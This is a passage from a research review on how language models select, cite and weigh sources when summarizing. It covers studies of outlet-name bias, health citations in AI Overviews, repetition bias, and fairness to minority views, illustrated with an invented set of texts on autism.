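A search usually returns more than a short summary can use, so the model has to select. In *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) tested whether the name attached to a text affects that selection. This is a separate question from which text a model believes when two contradict each other. They measured source preference directly and indirectly in twelve models, most of them small. In the direct test, a model chose between two named sources, such as two newspapers. In the indirect test, it judged which of two articles had the higher journalistic standards, when both had the same meaning but were labelled with different outlets. The researchers controlled for the order of the articles, so a consistent choice had to come from the label.

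The larger models had strong and largely similar preferences, while the smallest had weak ones. Rankings from the direct test often differed from those in the indirect test, so asking a chatbot which sources it trusts is a poor way to find out which ones it will use.

Khan and colleagues then tested models on real news. For each of 3,855 events, a model had to choose between three articles, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. The researchers hid the outlets' names in one condition, showed them in another, and swapped them between articles in others. Khan and colleagues conclude that the names affected the choices more than the content did, and that they added to an existing skew against right-leaning articles. Articles from right-leaning outlets did well when they carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist one. An instruction not to favour any source did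 little to reduce the skew, and sometimes increased it.

These models can be defended, since a reader who has to judge an article's standards and can't check its facts would also consider who published it. Some of their preferences were sensible. The models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for papers on health, but only 19% for papers on computer vision. Khan and colleagues take no position on whether such preferences are desirable. Other results are harder to defend. GPT-4.1-Nano chose the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time under its full name and 53% under its social media handle, and some models preferred outlets with fewer followers.

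Texts with identical content are rare outside a laboratory, so *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared search results from different websites that met exactly the same user requirements. The study tested twelve models as agents, which run searches and act on the results by themselves. The models, including recent ones such as GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, handled 4,822 requests for products, hotels and research papers. Another model, which couldn't see the sources, checked which requirements each result met. The researchers rotated each list so that every result appeared once in every position, then classified each website by whether a given model preferred it, avoided it or was neutral. Ten of the twelve models preferred Booking.com, for example, while half avoided its competitor Expedia.

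The researchers then looked at pairs in which one item met one requirement fewer than the other, and counted the cases where the agent selected only one of the two. The figures are medians across models and types of request:

| Source of the worse item | Source of the better item | How often the worse item won |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred | Dispreferred | 68% |
| Neutral | Neutral | 19% |
| Dispreferred | Preferred | 2% |

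The 68% covers only one kind of pair, so it is not the share of all users who get a worse item. The items could also have differed in ways that the list of requirements missed. Two further experiments address the second problem. In one, hiding web addresses and source names weakened the preferences without removing them. The other, which gave stronger evidence, swapped the source labels on two items and changed nothing else. Every model selected the same item more often under the preferred label. The increases ranged from 3 to 65 percentage points, though a few of the smaller ones could be chance.

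Song and colleagues also tested how such a preference could arise. They trained three models to choose the better of two products, each labeled with the name of an invented shop such as "Kelto-Varnis". When one shop had the better product in 80% of the training examples, the models learned to use its name as a shortcut for quality and later chose its products 70% to 75% of the time, even when both products were equally good. When the shop had the better product in only half of the examples, the models developed no preference.

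Missing information was another cause. When a product's description left out the price, agents sometimes reasoned that the preferred shop was usually cheap. Adding the same price to both descriptions reduced the preference in all five models tested, by 3 to 28 points. Telling the agents that the web address had nothing to do with the price made almost no difference.

These experiments covered products, hotels, research papers and news, so applying them to patients' accounts is an inference, though it seems plausible. If developers reward answers based on hospital pages more often than answers based on personal blogs, a model could learn to favour the hospital's name even on a question that the blog answers better. Essays also tend to lack credentials and sample sizes, and a model might fill those gaps with assumptions about the writer. But the journal result shows that preferences can depend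 on the topic, so a model might favour an autistic writer on questions about being autistic. Neither team tested this by giving models the same essay under the names of a hospital, a newspaper and an autistic blogger.

### What the model cites

A model can read two articles and cite only one of them. Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, studied this with 1,340 questions about news events from 2024. Each question came with two short passages, one from a left-leaning outlet and one from a right-leaning outlet, and either passage could answer it. Five models wrote answers with citations. The researchers then calculated:

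citation preference index = (left citations − right citations) ÷ (left citations + right citations)

The index is zero if a model cites both sides equally, and 100% if it cites only the left. All five models leaned modestly left, with scores between 5% and 11%. A score of 10% means 55 of every 100 citations go to the left-leaning outlet and 45 to the right-leaning one.

Standard retrieval methods scored the two sides as almost equally relevant to the questions, so the tilt came from the model, not the search. Dai and colleagues removed the outlets' names in one experiment and swapped them in another, and concluded that the names caused the tilt. The models could identify an outlet's politics almost perfectly from its name, but did poorly from the text alone. Asking for less bias didn't help in Khan and colleagues' experiment, and here it made the tilt worse.

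### Who gets cited in health answers

On health questions, AI Overviews cite much the same kinds of institution as ordinary search does, in somewhat different proportions. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, submitted 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and compared the citations in the overviews with the top five ordinary results. They left out videos and forum threads. These are some of the most common sites among the remaining pages:

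| Site | Share of overview citations | Share of top-five results |
|---|---|---|
| US National Institutes of Health, including its research archives | 12.5% | 12.1% |
| Cleveland Clinic | 4.7% | 8.0% |
| Mayo Clinic | 3.9% | 5.8% |
| CDC | 2.9% | 3.4% |
| WebMD | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Healthline | 1.8% | 1.3% |
| UK National Health Service | 1.5% | 3.1% |

Agnoli and colleagues object to the shift from hospitals and public agencies towards commercial publishers such as WebMD. The shift may matter for accuracy, although the differences in quality scores were small. It probably matters less for framing, because WebMD and Cleveland Clinic pages on autism are both likely to start from diagnosis and symptoms.

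The quality scores favour professional sources. A page passes the authorship test only if it has a credentialed author or reviewer, or is on a list of trusted health sites. The autistic adult's essay would fail however good it was. Agnoli and colleagues recommend that Google give preference to academic and government sites. That might well make the answers more accurate, but it would also make it harder for personal accounts to reach the summary.

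Video is a large exception to the dominance of medical websites. *Health-related AI Overviews turn to YouTube 2–3x more than trusted medical sites* (Deda, 2026) covers 465,823 citations from 50,807 German health searches. Deda did the study for SE Ranking, a company that sells tools for tracking search results. YouTube was the most cited site, with 4.4% of citations. Zha and Chang also found that YouTube ranked first in the United States, ahead of the Mayo Clinic, the CDC and the World Health Organization.

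Deda's headline compares YouTube with individual medical sites. Together, hospitals, insurers, health charities and other sources she classes as more reliable received 34% of the citations, almost eight times YouTube's share. She also reports that government and academic sources received only about 1%, but this depends on how she sorted them. Her figures imply that one official health portal, gesundheitsinformation.de, received about 1.3% of all citations, so she must have counted it in another category.

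It is unclear whether overviews use more video than ordinary search does. In Deda's data, YouTube came first in the overviews but eleventh in the ordinary results. Xu and colleagues found the opposite for social media and video sites as a group, which supplied 11% of the citations in health overviews and 22% of the links on the first page of results. Deda excluded the video boxes that Google inserts among its results, while Xu and colleagues counted every link on the page. This difference may explain much of the disagreement. Xu and colleagues also had only 74 health overviews.

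Forums appear to play a small part in AI Overviews. Reddit received under 1% of the citations that Xu and colleagues collected across all topics. It may matter more in other AI tools. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, highlights their reliance on Reddit and on government websites. It also estimates that about 16% of the sources cited on politics, health and the environment contained AI-generated text. Some summaries therefore restate text that an AI had already generated, and hedges and attributions tend to disappear over successive AI rewrites.

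None of these counts shows how many patients' accounts reach a summary, because a YouTube link could lead to a psychiatrist or to someone describing their own psychosis. The most cited channels are mostly institutional. Zha and Chang's list starts with three American hospital systems, and 24 of the 25 most cited videos in Deda's data came from medical channels. But those 25 videos were less than 1% of the YouTube links, so the rest could be quite different. To count patients' accounts, researchers would have to sort the sources by who is speaking, not just by website.

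### The Guardian's reporting on mental health

In January 2026, the Guardian published an investigation in which charities and health experts criticized AI Overviews on medical topics. According to Search Engine Journal, Stephen Buckley, head of information at the British mental health charity Mind, said that some overviews on psychosis and eating disorders gave "very dangerous advice" and that some could lead people to avoid seeking help. Slashdot's *Google AI Overviews Put People at Risk of Harm* (2026) reports that another charity repeated a search and got different summaries that drew on different sources.

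Google replied that the vast majority of its overviews were factual and that many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots". It also said that overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets, the extracts from web pages that it has long shown above its results. Both sides could be right, because the examples can't show how often bad advice occurs, and even a low error rate can harm many people at Google's scale.

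The complaint was about harmful advice, not missing perspectives, and the remedies for the two can conflict. For example, some online communities encourage disordered eating, so a system that drew on more personal accounts of eating disorders would need to exclude material from these communities. Mind has since started a year-long inquiry into AI and mental health. PIF's *Mind charity launches first global inquiry into AI and mental health* says it will include people with lived experience as well as doctors, policymakers and technology companies.

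### Whether the cited pages support the summary

Citation counts are useful evidence about framing only if the citations reflect what the model used. Xu and colleagues split about 7,500 overviews into 98,020 claims and had a model check each one against the cited pages. It found that 11% lacked support. The pages didn't mention 7.0% of the claims, contradicted 2.7% and disagreed with one another about 1.4%. The researchers couldn't read the social media and video pages. If those pages supported every claim they might have supported, the unsupported share would fall to about 5%. Health overviews had more support than average, at 95% of claims.

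Agnoli and colleagues got a much worse result for health. They estimate that only 57% of cited statements were supported, give or take about 12 points. Another 21% of all statements were factual claims with no citation. Their questions were longer and harder than typical searches, and their test was stricter. They counted a statement as supported only if the particular pages attached to it supported it, so a correct claim with a citation to the wrong page would fail. Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page cited in the overview.

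An answer can also be right without its citations supporting it. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* describes a check of 4,326 searches by the AI company Oumi for the New York Times. When Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, accuracy rose from 85% to 91%, but the share of correct answers that the linked pages didn't confirm also rose, from 37% to 56%. Google said that the study had "serious holes". In Agnoli and colleagues' data, answers with well-supported statements were no more accurate than others, and answers without citations scored about the same as answers with them. One explanation they offer, which their data can't confirm or rule out, is that Gemini writes partly from memory and then looks for pages that match. If so, the cited pages may have had little influence on the framing, and adding patients' accounts to the search results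 might not change it much.

A summary can be one-sided even when its sources support every claim, because these checks test claims one at a time. An overview that described autism only as a set of deficits would pass if it cited a page of diagnostic criteria. Few readers would discover what it left out, since earlier research cited by Zha and Chang found that people visit a source linked in an overview only about 1% of the time.

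## Which source a model believes when sources conflict

The texts a model receives can contradict one another. If one report says that a clinic opened in March and another says May, a one-line summary has room for only one month. The experiments on named outlets mostly compared articles that didn't disagree, so they don't show which source a model believes when two conflict.

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) found that models favoured official sources over individuals when the two conflicted, but that showing an individual's claim a second time was enough to reverse this. Saying that a model "believes" a source is shorthand here for saying that naming the source makes the model more likely to give that source's answer.

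### Invented facts from invented sources

Schuster and colleagues invented the people and newspapers they used, because a model may have learned about real ones during training, which would muddle the results. They started with 373 fictional people, buildings, companies and other entities, and changed one detail at a time to make 7,440 pairs of records. The records in each pair differ in a single fact, and both versions are equally plausible. In one pair, the birthday of a small business owner called Sarah Kim is 15 October 1986 in one table and 14 August 1987 in the other. The tables contain nothing to show which date is right.

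The sources were of four types:

- government agencies, such as the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights
- newspapers, such as the Melvidra News Press
- named people, such as Matthew Chen
- social media users, such as @GrantedMortal7505

The researchers tested 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download, from the Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma families. All of them date from 2024 or early 2025. Each model had to choose answer A or answer B, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to each letter. This reveals small shifts that a single answer would hide. They then calculated:

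source preference = probability of A with sources named − probability of A with no sources named

Suppose a model gives the 1986 birthday a probability of 0.50 when neither table has a source. The researchers then credit the table with that birthday to the civil registry and the other to a social media user, and the probability rises to 0.56. The model's preference for the government source is the difference, 6 percentage points.

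The subtraction matters because many models favour an answer for reasons unrelated to its source, such as its place in the prompt. A model that moves from 0.70 to 0.73 has a source preference of only 3 points, even though it leans strongly towards A. Schuster and colleagues also ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results over the whole set.

### Government, then newspapers, then individuals

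All 13 models preferred a fact with a named source to one marked "No source available". When both facts had sources, the overall ranking was government first, newspapers second, and people and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. The overall ranking stayed the same when the researchers changed the answer labels or reworded the instructions. The advantage of having any source was less robust. When the researchers omitted the "No source available" label, crediting the other fact to an individual no longer reliably made models prefer it.

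Models also preferred newspapers with a large circulation and social media users with many followers. The newspaper preference disappeared when the researchers relabelled the circulation figures as article ID numbers, which suggests that large numbers alone did not cause it.

Personal details had much weaker effects. Most models slightly favoured people with academic titles, women and older people. The human studies that Schuster and colleagues cite found that people rated men as more credible, so the models' preference for women doesn't simply reflect human judgments. If these results carry over to real texts, adding "Dr" to an essayist's name would make models favour the essay slightly more, but still far less than a text from an institution.

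Schuster and colleagues repeated the test with a third option, "Can't be answered", because a forced choice could create a preference that a model would not otherwise show. This option is the sensible answer to the Sarah Kim question, but eight of the 13 models gave it a probability below 10% when no sources were named. Eleven models still produced the same ranking of sources.

### Witnesses and copies

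A claim can be persuasive because an authority makes it, several people agree on it, or it is repeated. Outside a laboratory these tend to occur together, since a claim that many people make also appears many times. Schuster and colleagues separated them by presenting one government table alongside conflicting claims from social media users in three arrangements. The last column shows the average change in source preference, in percentage points, from a baseline of one agency against one user.

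| Against the government's table | Users | Copies of their table | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two users, each with a table | 2 | 2 | 33.9 |
| One user, whose table appears twice | 1 | 2 | 30.0 |
| Two users credited on a single table | 2 | 1 | 6.2 |

In both arrangements with two copies, all 13 models switched to the users' answer. With a single copy, they stayed with the government's.

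The models responded much more to repeated text than to additional sources. An extra copy from the same source moved them by 30 points, while an extra source without an extra copy moved them by about 6. Adding both moved them by 33.9 points, hardly more than the copy alone. Their apparent deference to a majority is therefore mostly a response to repetition. A second source can be a good reason to change one's mind if it didn't just copy the first, but a repeated copy adds no evidence. The models even favored two copies of an unsourced table over one table with a named source.

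Newer models also give little weight to claims about how many people agree. Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, gave four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, difficult multiple-choice questions with a one-sentence hint that pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched from a correct answer to the wrong one 41.1% of the time when the hint attributed it to a subject expert, compared with 12.5% when the hint attributed it to most people. The gap varied a lot between models, from 17% versus 9% for GPT-5.4 to 66% versus 9% for Gemma 4.

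Some of this deference is reasonable. The questions were hard enough that the models got only about half right without a hint, and an expert is more likely than a crowd to know the answer. But the hints identified the source only as an "expert" and gave no name or argument.

### How far the two effects extend

Identical tables are an artificial kind of repetition, since claims repeated on the web are usually reworded. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) collected web pages on 1,635 controversial yes-or-no questions, removed the source names, and gave four models evidence against their initial answers. The evidence came either from different pages or from a single page reworded several times. The rewordings changed more answers in all four models. The gap was largest for a Gemini 2.5 model, which changed 75.6% of its answers with rewordings and 63.7% with different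 pages. With only one or two documents, different pages changed more answers in the largest model, and the advantage of rewording appeared as documents were added. Asking the models to reason step by step made almost no difference.

The effect was weaker when the model had already seen a document on each side. In that setting, the largest model gave more weight to new pages than to rewordings, though some smaller models still did the reverse. Most summaries of a contested topic start from texts on several sides, so this is probably the more relevant result.

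Repetition matters less when nothing is in dispute. In *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026) asked small models to answer questions about invented events using retrieved documents, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Extra copies or rewordings of a document didn't significantly improve the answers, but documents of different genres, such as a news story and a blog post, improved them by 17% to 47%. They describe the repetition in Schuster and colleagues' study as a tiebreaker between contradictory claims. This seems right, because the two tables offered no other basis for choosing.

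The same point may explain why an older study found little sign that models rank sources. According to Ross and colleagues, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024) showed that models mostly followed the text most relevant to the question and largely ignored its source. Schuster and colleagues used equally relevant tables that differed only in their source. In real search results, relevance could easily outweigh the source.

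Some models can distinguish repeated evidence from independent evidence. *GraphEcho* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a fictional research claim supported by one study, by the same study presented in five ways, or by five separate studies. Only the separate studies should make a reader more confident. The small model Qwen3-4B's confidence rose from 87.5% with one study to 95.0% with five presentations of it and 95.4% with five separate studies. GPT-5-mini's confidence fell from 76.2% to 71.7% with the repeated study but rose to 79.6% with separate ones. When the researchers added an opposing study, however, repeating the supporting one also raised GPT-5-mini's confidence, though not enough to change its verdict.

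Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, also found differences between models. They had four small models scroll through simulated social media feeds in which one post kept reappearing, then rate how true it was. Repetition specifically raised Gemma-3-4B's truth ratings. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's ratings on everything, including how interesting the posts were, and didn't change GPT-5-nano's truth ratings.

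Repetition bias is therefore well established in small and older models, but less consistent in newer ones. None of these studies tested the strongest current models.

### Training a model to discount copies

The easiest remedy is to instruct the model. Schuster and colleagues told models to assess the credibility of the sources, adding that "simple repetition of information should not influence your choice". This reduced the effect of repetition in every model family, but only the largest Llama model returned to its original ranking of sources. Asking the models to consider credibility without mentioning repetition helped slightly less.

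Further training worked better. The researchers took Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models, and kept a frozen copy of it as a teacher. The teacher saw each pair of tables once. The student, a trainable version of the same model, saw the same pair both with and without one table repeated, and training pushed its answer probabilities towards the teacher's in both cases:

training loss = 0.2 × (difference from teacher without repetition) + 0.8 × (difference from teacher with repetition)

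The larger term trains the student to answer as if it had not seen the extra copy. The smaller term preserves the student's existing preferences, and a short final stage of training used only that term.

Training used only newspapers and named people as sources, and the test used government agencies and social media users, so the student could not succeed by memorizing the sources. With this training and an instruction to consider credibility, the change caused by repetition fell 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.55, in contests between a government source and an unsourced table. The model kept 72.5% of its preference for government without repetition, which fell from 29.6 points to 21.5. In contests between government and social media users, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 points to 7.2.

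This result covers only one small model and one kind of task, and Schuster and colleagues don't know whether the method would work on realistic documents. Deleting exact duplicates with a simple program would do the same job. It is harder to handle ten articles that make the same point in different words, when some writers copied one another and others reached the point independently.

A model that has learned to ignore copies may also ignore independent agreement. After the training, two users who each had their own table had about as much influence as two users credited on one table, who had little to begin with. This is defensible for exact copies, but if a hundred autistic adults separately describe the same experience, their agreement is evidence, and a model shouldn't treat it as copying. Wang and colleagues found a related problem when they trained Qwen3-4B to stop revisiting evidence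 it had already seen. Its accuracy on invented claims rose by 41.5 points, but it stopped searching earlier, missed more of the available sources, and became less accurate on real scientific claims.

### Conflicts in written answers

A written summary can report both sides of a dispute, say who holds each view, or leave the dispute out, rather than choose one side. The few studies of written answers suggest that models use conflicting texts unevenly and often don't mention the conflict.

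In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked models for balanced summaries of 1,010 sets of texts that take different positions on political and social questions. They estimated each text's contribution by checking how much less probable the summary became without it, and scored how unequal the contributions were from 0 (all equal) to 1 (everything from one text). GPT-5 scored 0.30, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.31 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.34. With two texts, a score of 0.30 would mean contributions of 65% and 35%. That imbalance is noticeable but not extreme, and some of it may be harmless, since one text can contain more information than another.

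Texts near the start of the input tended to contribute more. Naphade found a small effect in the same direction, so order is a third influence alongside authority and repetition. A summary that draws unevenly on its sources can still be accurate. In Yang and colleagues' test, the supplied texts supported 92.5% of one model's claims, though its inequality score was 0.345, slightly worse than Gemini's.

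Asking a model for balance may not change much. In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3-32B write three-paragraph reports on 100 contentious subjects, using documents that disagreed. Another model split the reports into individual claims and checked each one against every document. For about half of the claims, at least one document supported the claim and another contradicted it. Detailed instructions to hedge, attribute claims and point out conflicts changed this share by less than two percentage points.

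The measure may be unfair to those instructions. "Clinicians describe deficits, while autistic adults describe mutual misunderstanding" is a good way to report a disagreement, but the checker could split it into two claims and count each as contradicted, as Liu and colleagues suggest. Their averages also imply that, for a typical disputed claim, about 30% or fewer of the relevant documents contradicted it, so the reports mostly stated what most of the documents supported. This fits a preference for the more frequent view, although a claim picked at random from the documents would also tend to match the majority.

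A model's reasoning can include a conflict that its answer leaves out. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) examines a different kind of conflict, between a supplied document and the model's existing knowledge. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, were given documents that contradicted answers they had reliably got right. Only about a third of the multiple-choice responses, each with a short justification, mentioned the contradiction. For Gemini and two open-weight models, it appeared considerably more often in the reasoning, which chat products often hide, than in the answer. The documents misled the models most in psychology, where the responses also mentioned the contradiction least.

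A vague warning wouldn't solve this. *Accurate but Not Humble* (2026) uses a stricter test that requires an answer to identify the particular disagreement or alternative, so "this may be wrong" doesn't count. To pass, a summary about autism would have to say who disagrees and about what.

Free-form summaries don't always adopt the official account. *Attributable by Construction* (2026) gives an example in which a model summarized five news reports on a drug recall. The manufacturer blamed an outside supplier for an impurity, while investigators from the US drug regulator traced it to the manufacturer's own plant. The summary linked the impurity to the supplier and left out the investigators' finding. One example can't establish a pattern, but the ranking from the forced-choice experiment describes an average tendency with other influences removed, so individual summaries can differ from it.

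### A prediction for the ten texts on autism

These results suggest an untested prediction for the invented set of ten texts. A model would probably favour the three clinical texts because of their authority. Schuster and colleagues tested government agencies, not clinics, but the strong effect of the word "expert" in Ravikiran and Vohra's experiment suggests that clinicians would benefit too. The press would probably benefit from repetition, since four of the ten texts tell much the same story about a family that has lost a child to autism, and newspapers also rank above individuals on authority. The autistic adult's essay would have neither advantage, because it comes from one individual and makes its point once.

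If this is right, the summary would define autism as the clinicians do and take its emotional content from the newspapers. The essay would be more likely to influence the summary if it came first in the input, or if the user's question closely matched its subject.

There are good reasons to doubt the prediction. The main experiment made models choose between two birthdays, at most one of which could be correct. The clinical texts and the essay don't contradict each other, so a summary could include both. The press stories concern different families, so they repeat a frame more than any particular fact, and no study here measured whether repeating a frame has the same effect as repeating a fact.

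The ranking could also depend on the subject. Schuster and colleagues mention a 1951 study in which Americans trusted the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* about atomic submarines. An individual with relevant expertise can outrank an institution, and an autistic writer has expertise on what it is like to be autistic. It is unknown whether a model would rank the writer higher for this expertise.

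Schuster and colleagues don't claim that the models' ranking is right. They think trust in institutions is generally good, but note that institutions tend to reproduce society's inequalities of power, and that marginalized people can be more credible than an institution that drowns them out. Their repair doesn't solve this problem, because it preserves whatever ranking the model already has. In the retrained Gemma model, the preference for government over social media users rose from 3.4 points to 9.1. A similar repair applied to the ten texts would probably remove the newspapers' advantage but still leave the essay ranked below the clinicians.

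## How minority views fare when many texts are merged

Six of the ten invented texts on autism are newspaper stories, three come from clinicians, and one is the essay by an autistic adult. To judge whether a summary unfairly neglects the essay, we need a standard for how much space a single text should get. Researchers mostly use two standards, which lead to very different answers.

### Proportional and equal coverage

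*Fairness for Whom?* (2021) defines both. Under proportional representation, a group's share of the summary matches its share of the input. Under equal representation, every group gets the same amount of the summary, however many texts it contributed. A ten-sentence summary would divide like this:

| Group | Texts | Proportional | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspapers | 6 | 6 sentences | 3.3 sentences |
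| Clinicians | 3 | 3 sentences | 3.3 sentences |
| Autistic adult | 1 | 1 sentence | 3.3 sentences |

The choice barely affects the clinicians but matters a lot for the essay, because one sentence can state the writer's claim, while three can also give reasons for it.

Equal coverage depends on how someone groups the texts. If the tragedy stories and the hidden-genius stories count separately, there are four groups and the essay gets 2.5 sentences. Splitting the clinicians into psychiatrists and speech therapists would shrink the essay's share further. Proportional coverage avoids this problem because the essay is one text in ten however we group the other nine.

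But proportional coverage depends on the ten texts being a fair sample of people whose opinions should count equally. If a council surveys residents at random about a bus route and 10% object, a summary that gives the objection a tenth of its space accurately shows how common it is among residents. Web search results reflect what people publish and what the search engine ranks highly. If six of the ten texts are newspaper stories, that is evidence that newspapers write a lot about autism, but most people who know about autism may not share the newspapers' view.

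Public consultations show how a count of texts can mislead. US agencies have to invite comments on proposed regulations, and Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026), in *DOCKET*, collected 42.3 million of these comments. A single 2017 proceeding on internet regulation drew about 25 million, many from campaigns in which people submitted the same template letter. The researchers grouped near-identical comments and analysed representative ones from each group. This keeps a campaign from dominating the analysis, but it also hides how many people sent the letter, which matters if the reader wants to know how many people share an objection and not just what the objections are. On online forums, a few very active people can cause the distortion. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, note that some platforms built for public deliberation limit how often each person can comment.

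Equal coverage assumes instead that each group deserves to be heard regardless of its size. *Fairness for Whom?* traces this to the moral idea that society should correct undeserved inequalities. There is a decent case for applying it to the essay, because autistic people rarely spoke in the press articles that Wodziński and colleagues studied, and their scarcity there is little evidence of the worth of their views. But applied mechanically, equal coverage would also give a third of the summary to one person with a baseless view. Some researchers avoid the choice. *Understanding Position Bias Effects on Fairness in Social Multi-Document Summarization* (2024) uses equal representation for posts in different dialects, but its dataset contains the same number of posts from each dialect group, so the two standards give the same result.

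### Texts that repeat one another

Counting sentences is crude because one sentence can report what many texts have in common. In *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe a set of reviews in which two thirds are positive and mostly make the same two points, while the negative third makes four different points. A summary that gave two thirds of its sentences to the positive reviews would have to repeat their points.

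Their alternative has the confusing name Equal Coverage, but it doesn't give each group equal space. It requires that a text from one group be as likely to support a given summary sentence as a text from any other group. A small language model estimates whether each text supports each sentence, and then:

unfairness = average over groups of | coverage of the group's texts − coverage of all texts |

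Suppose a four-sentence summary of the autism texts gives one sentence each to the tragedy stories, the genius stories, the clinicians and the essay, and each sentence is supported only by the texts it describes. Every text then supports one sentence in four, so the unfairness is zero. The same summary over-represents the essay by the proportional standard, because the essay gets 25% of the sentences instead of 10%. If we delete the essay's sentence, the other nine texts each support one sentence in three and the essay supports none. If the groups are newspapers, clinicians and the autistic adult, the unfairness rises to 0.12.

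This standard seems better suited to the ten texts than either of the simpler ones, because four similar stories get no extra space. But a summary consisting only of "Autism can affect communication" could score almost perfectly without conveying anyone's frame, because that sentence has some support in nearly all of the texts.

Li and colleagues compared a new measure, Equal Coverage, with an older one, proportional representation, on 25 GPT-3.5 summaries of product reviews. They chose summaries on which the two measures disagreed. Human ratings matched Equal Coverage on 17 and proportional representation on 8.

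The researchers then scored 13 models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, which are now old. On Amazon reviews, almost all of the models favoured the majority sentiment out of proportion to its share of the input. A review expressing that sentiment was more likely to be reflected in the summary than a review expressing the minority one.

The models' political lean varied with the type of text. All 13 over-represented left-leaning tweets, but most over-represented right-leaning news articles. The differences were small, and they suggest that a tilt measured on one kind of text may not carry over to another.

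### Minority opinions in public deliberation

Reviews and tweets are very different from a person's explanation of their views on a public question. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) uses a dataset, DeliberationBank, that is closer to this. The researchers asked 3,000 people in the United States, 300 for each of ten questions, to write an opinion on a subject such as tipping, refugees or vaccination. Five models summarized these opinions in groups of various sizes. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion and rated a summary on measures including representativeness, or how well it reflected their perspective.

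Human ratings are expensive, so the researchers used most of them to train a small model, DeliberationJudge, to predict the rest. The model takes a question, one person's opinion and a summary, and outputs scores from 0 to 1. The researchers used it to compare summaries by 18 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

To study minorities, researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions: whether the Trump administration's tariffs would help or harm the country, and how AI had changed the writer's life. They defined a minority in two ways.

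- Self-described: the writer answered yes when asked whether their opinion differed from that of most people in the US.
- Statistically unusual: a program converted each opinion into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then looked for opinions with few close neighbours. It compared tariff opinions only with others on the same side, and AI opinions only with others on the same theme, and flagged the most isolated tenth.

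Both kinds of minority got lower representativeness scores than everyone else:

| Group | Gap on tariffs | Gap on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Self-described minority | up to 0.08 | about 0.02 |
| Statistically unusual | 0.03 | 0.04 |

The gap was only 0.001 to 0.002 when the researchers picked opinions at random, so the size of the groups doesn't explain the result. They also repeated the search for unusual opinions on all ten original questions. The average gap was 0.036, compared with 0.001 for random groups, and it was between 0.031 and 0.040 for all 18 models. Switching models would therefore do little to help.

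The position of an opinion in the input made no meaningful difference. The paper's introduction lists order bias among its findings, but its experiment with two models and up to 1,000 comments showed no consistent trend. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, found that earlier texts contribute more. The results may differ because a single short comment among hundreds has little influence wherever it appears.

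### Why the two minorities barely overlap

Whether people felt their opinion was unusual was apparently almost unrelated to whether it was. Fewer than 10% of the opinions in either minority were in both. The paper also reports an "intersection rate" of 1.8% for tariffs and 2.6% for AI. If these are shares of all 1,000 opinions, 18 people on tariffs and 26 on AI were in both minorities, only slightly more than chance would produce.

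One self-described minority writer was unsure whether the tariffs would help and wanted more data, a common view. Another felt alone and unsupported, and valued AI as a place to talk about post-traumatic stress without being judged, but many others also mentioned AI as a source of support. By contrast, one statistically unusual writer thought that tariffs would restart conversations about race, and another used AI to help brew kombucha. Neither of these two thought of themselves as a minority, and they could not have known what the other 999 people had written.

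The researchers suggest that models overlook self-described minorities because these writers express themselves with less confidence or clarity, and that models overlook unusual opinions because they concentrate on dominant patterns. The researchers based these explanations on examples and didn't test them separately, but both are plausible. A summary of a debate usually lists positions, and "I'm not sure" doesn't add support to any of them. A summary can also reduce a personal story to a category, such as "some people use AI for emotional support", and leave out the loneliness that made the writer feel different. The autistic adult's essay faces the same risk, since a model could easily file the personal remark "I find them hard to read too" under "communication difficulties".

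Neither definition covers the most familiar kind of minority, the smaller side in an argument. The study searched for unusual opinions within each side, so it found people with unusual reasons for their position rather than people whose position was unpopular. It also did not compare social groups, such as disabled and non-disabled people.

### How large the gaps are

To combine ratings from 1 to 5 with comparisons between two summaries, the researchers extended the rating scale to run from −1 to 7 and then rescaled it to run from 0 to 1. One point on the original five-point scale is therefore 0.125. The largest gap, 0.08, is about 0.64 of a point, and the ten-question average of 0.036 is about 0.3 of a point.

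These differences are modest for an individual but not trivial within the study, where the overall scores of the best and worst of the 18 models differed by only 0.07. The overall score averages representativeness with three other qualities.

The bigger doubt is whether the judge scores representativeness accurately. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with human ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This was higher than for any general-purpose model, but it fell to 0.20 on two questions not in the training data. Random errors would mostly cancel out over 1,000 opinions, but a systematic error would not, and the random groups can't rule one out. If the judge gives hedged or peculiar opinions low scores whatever the summary contains, some of the gap would come from the judge.

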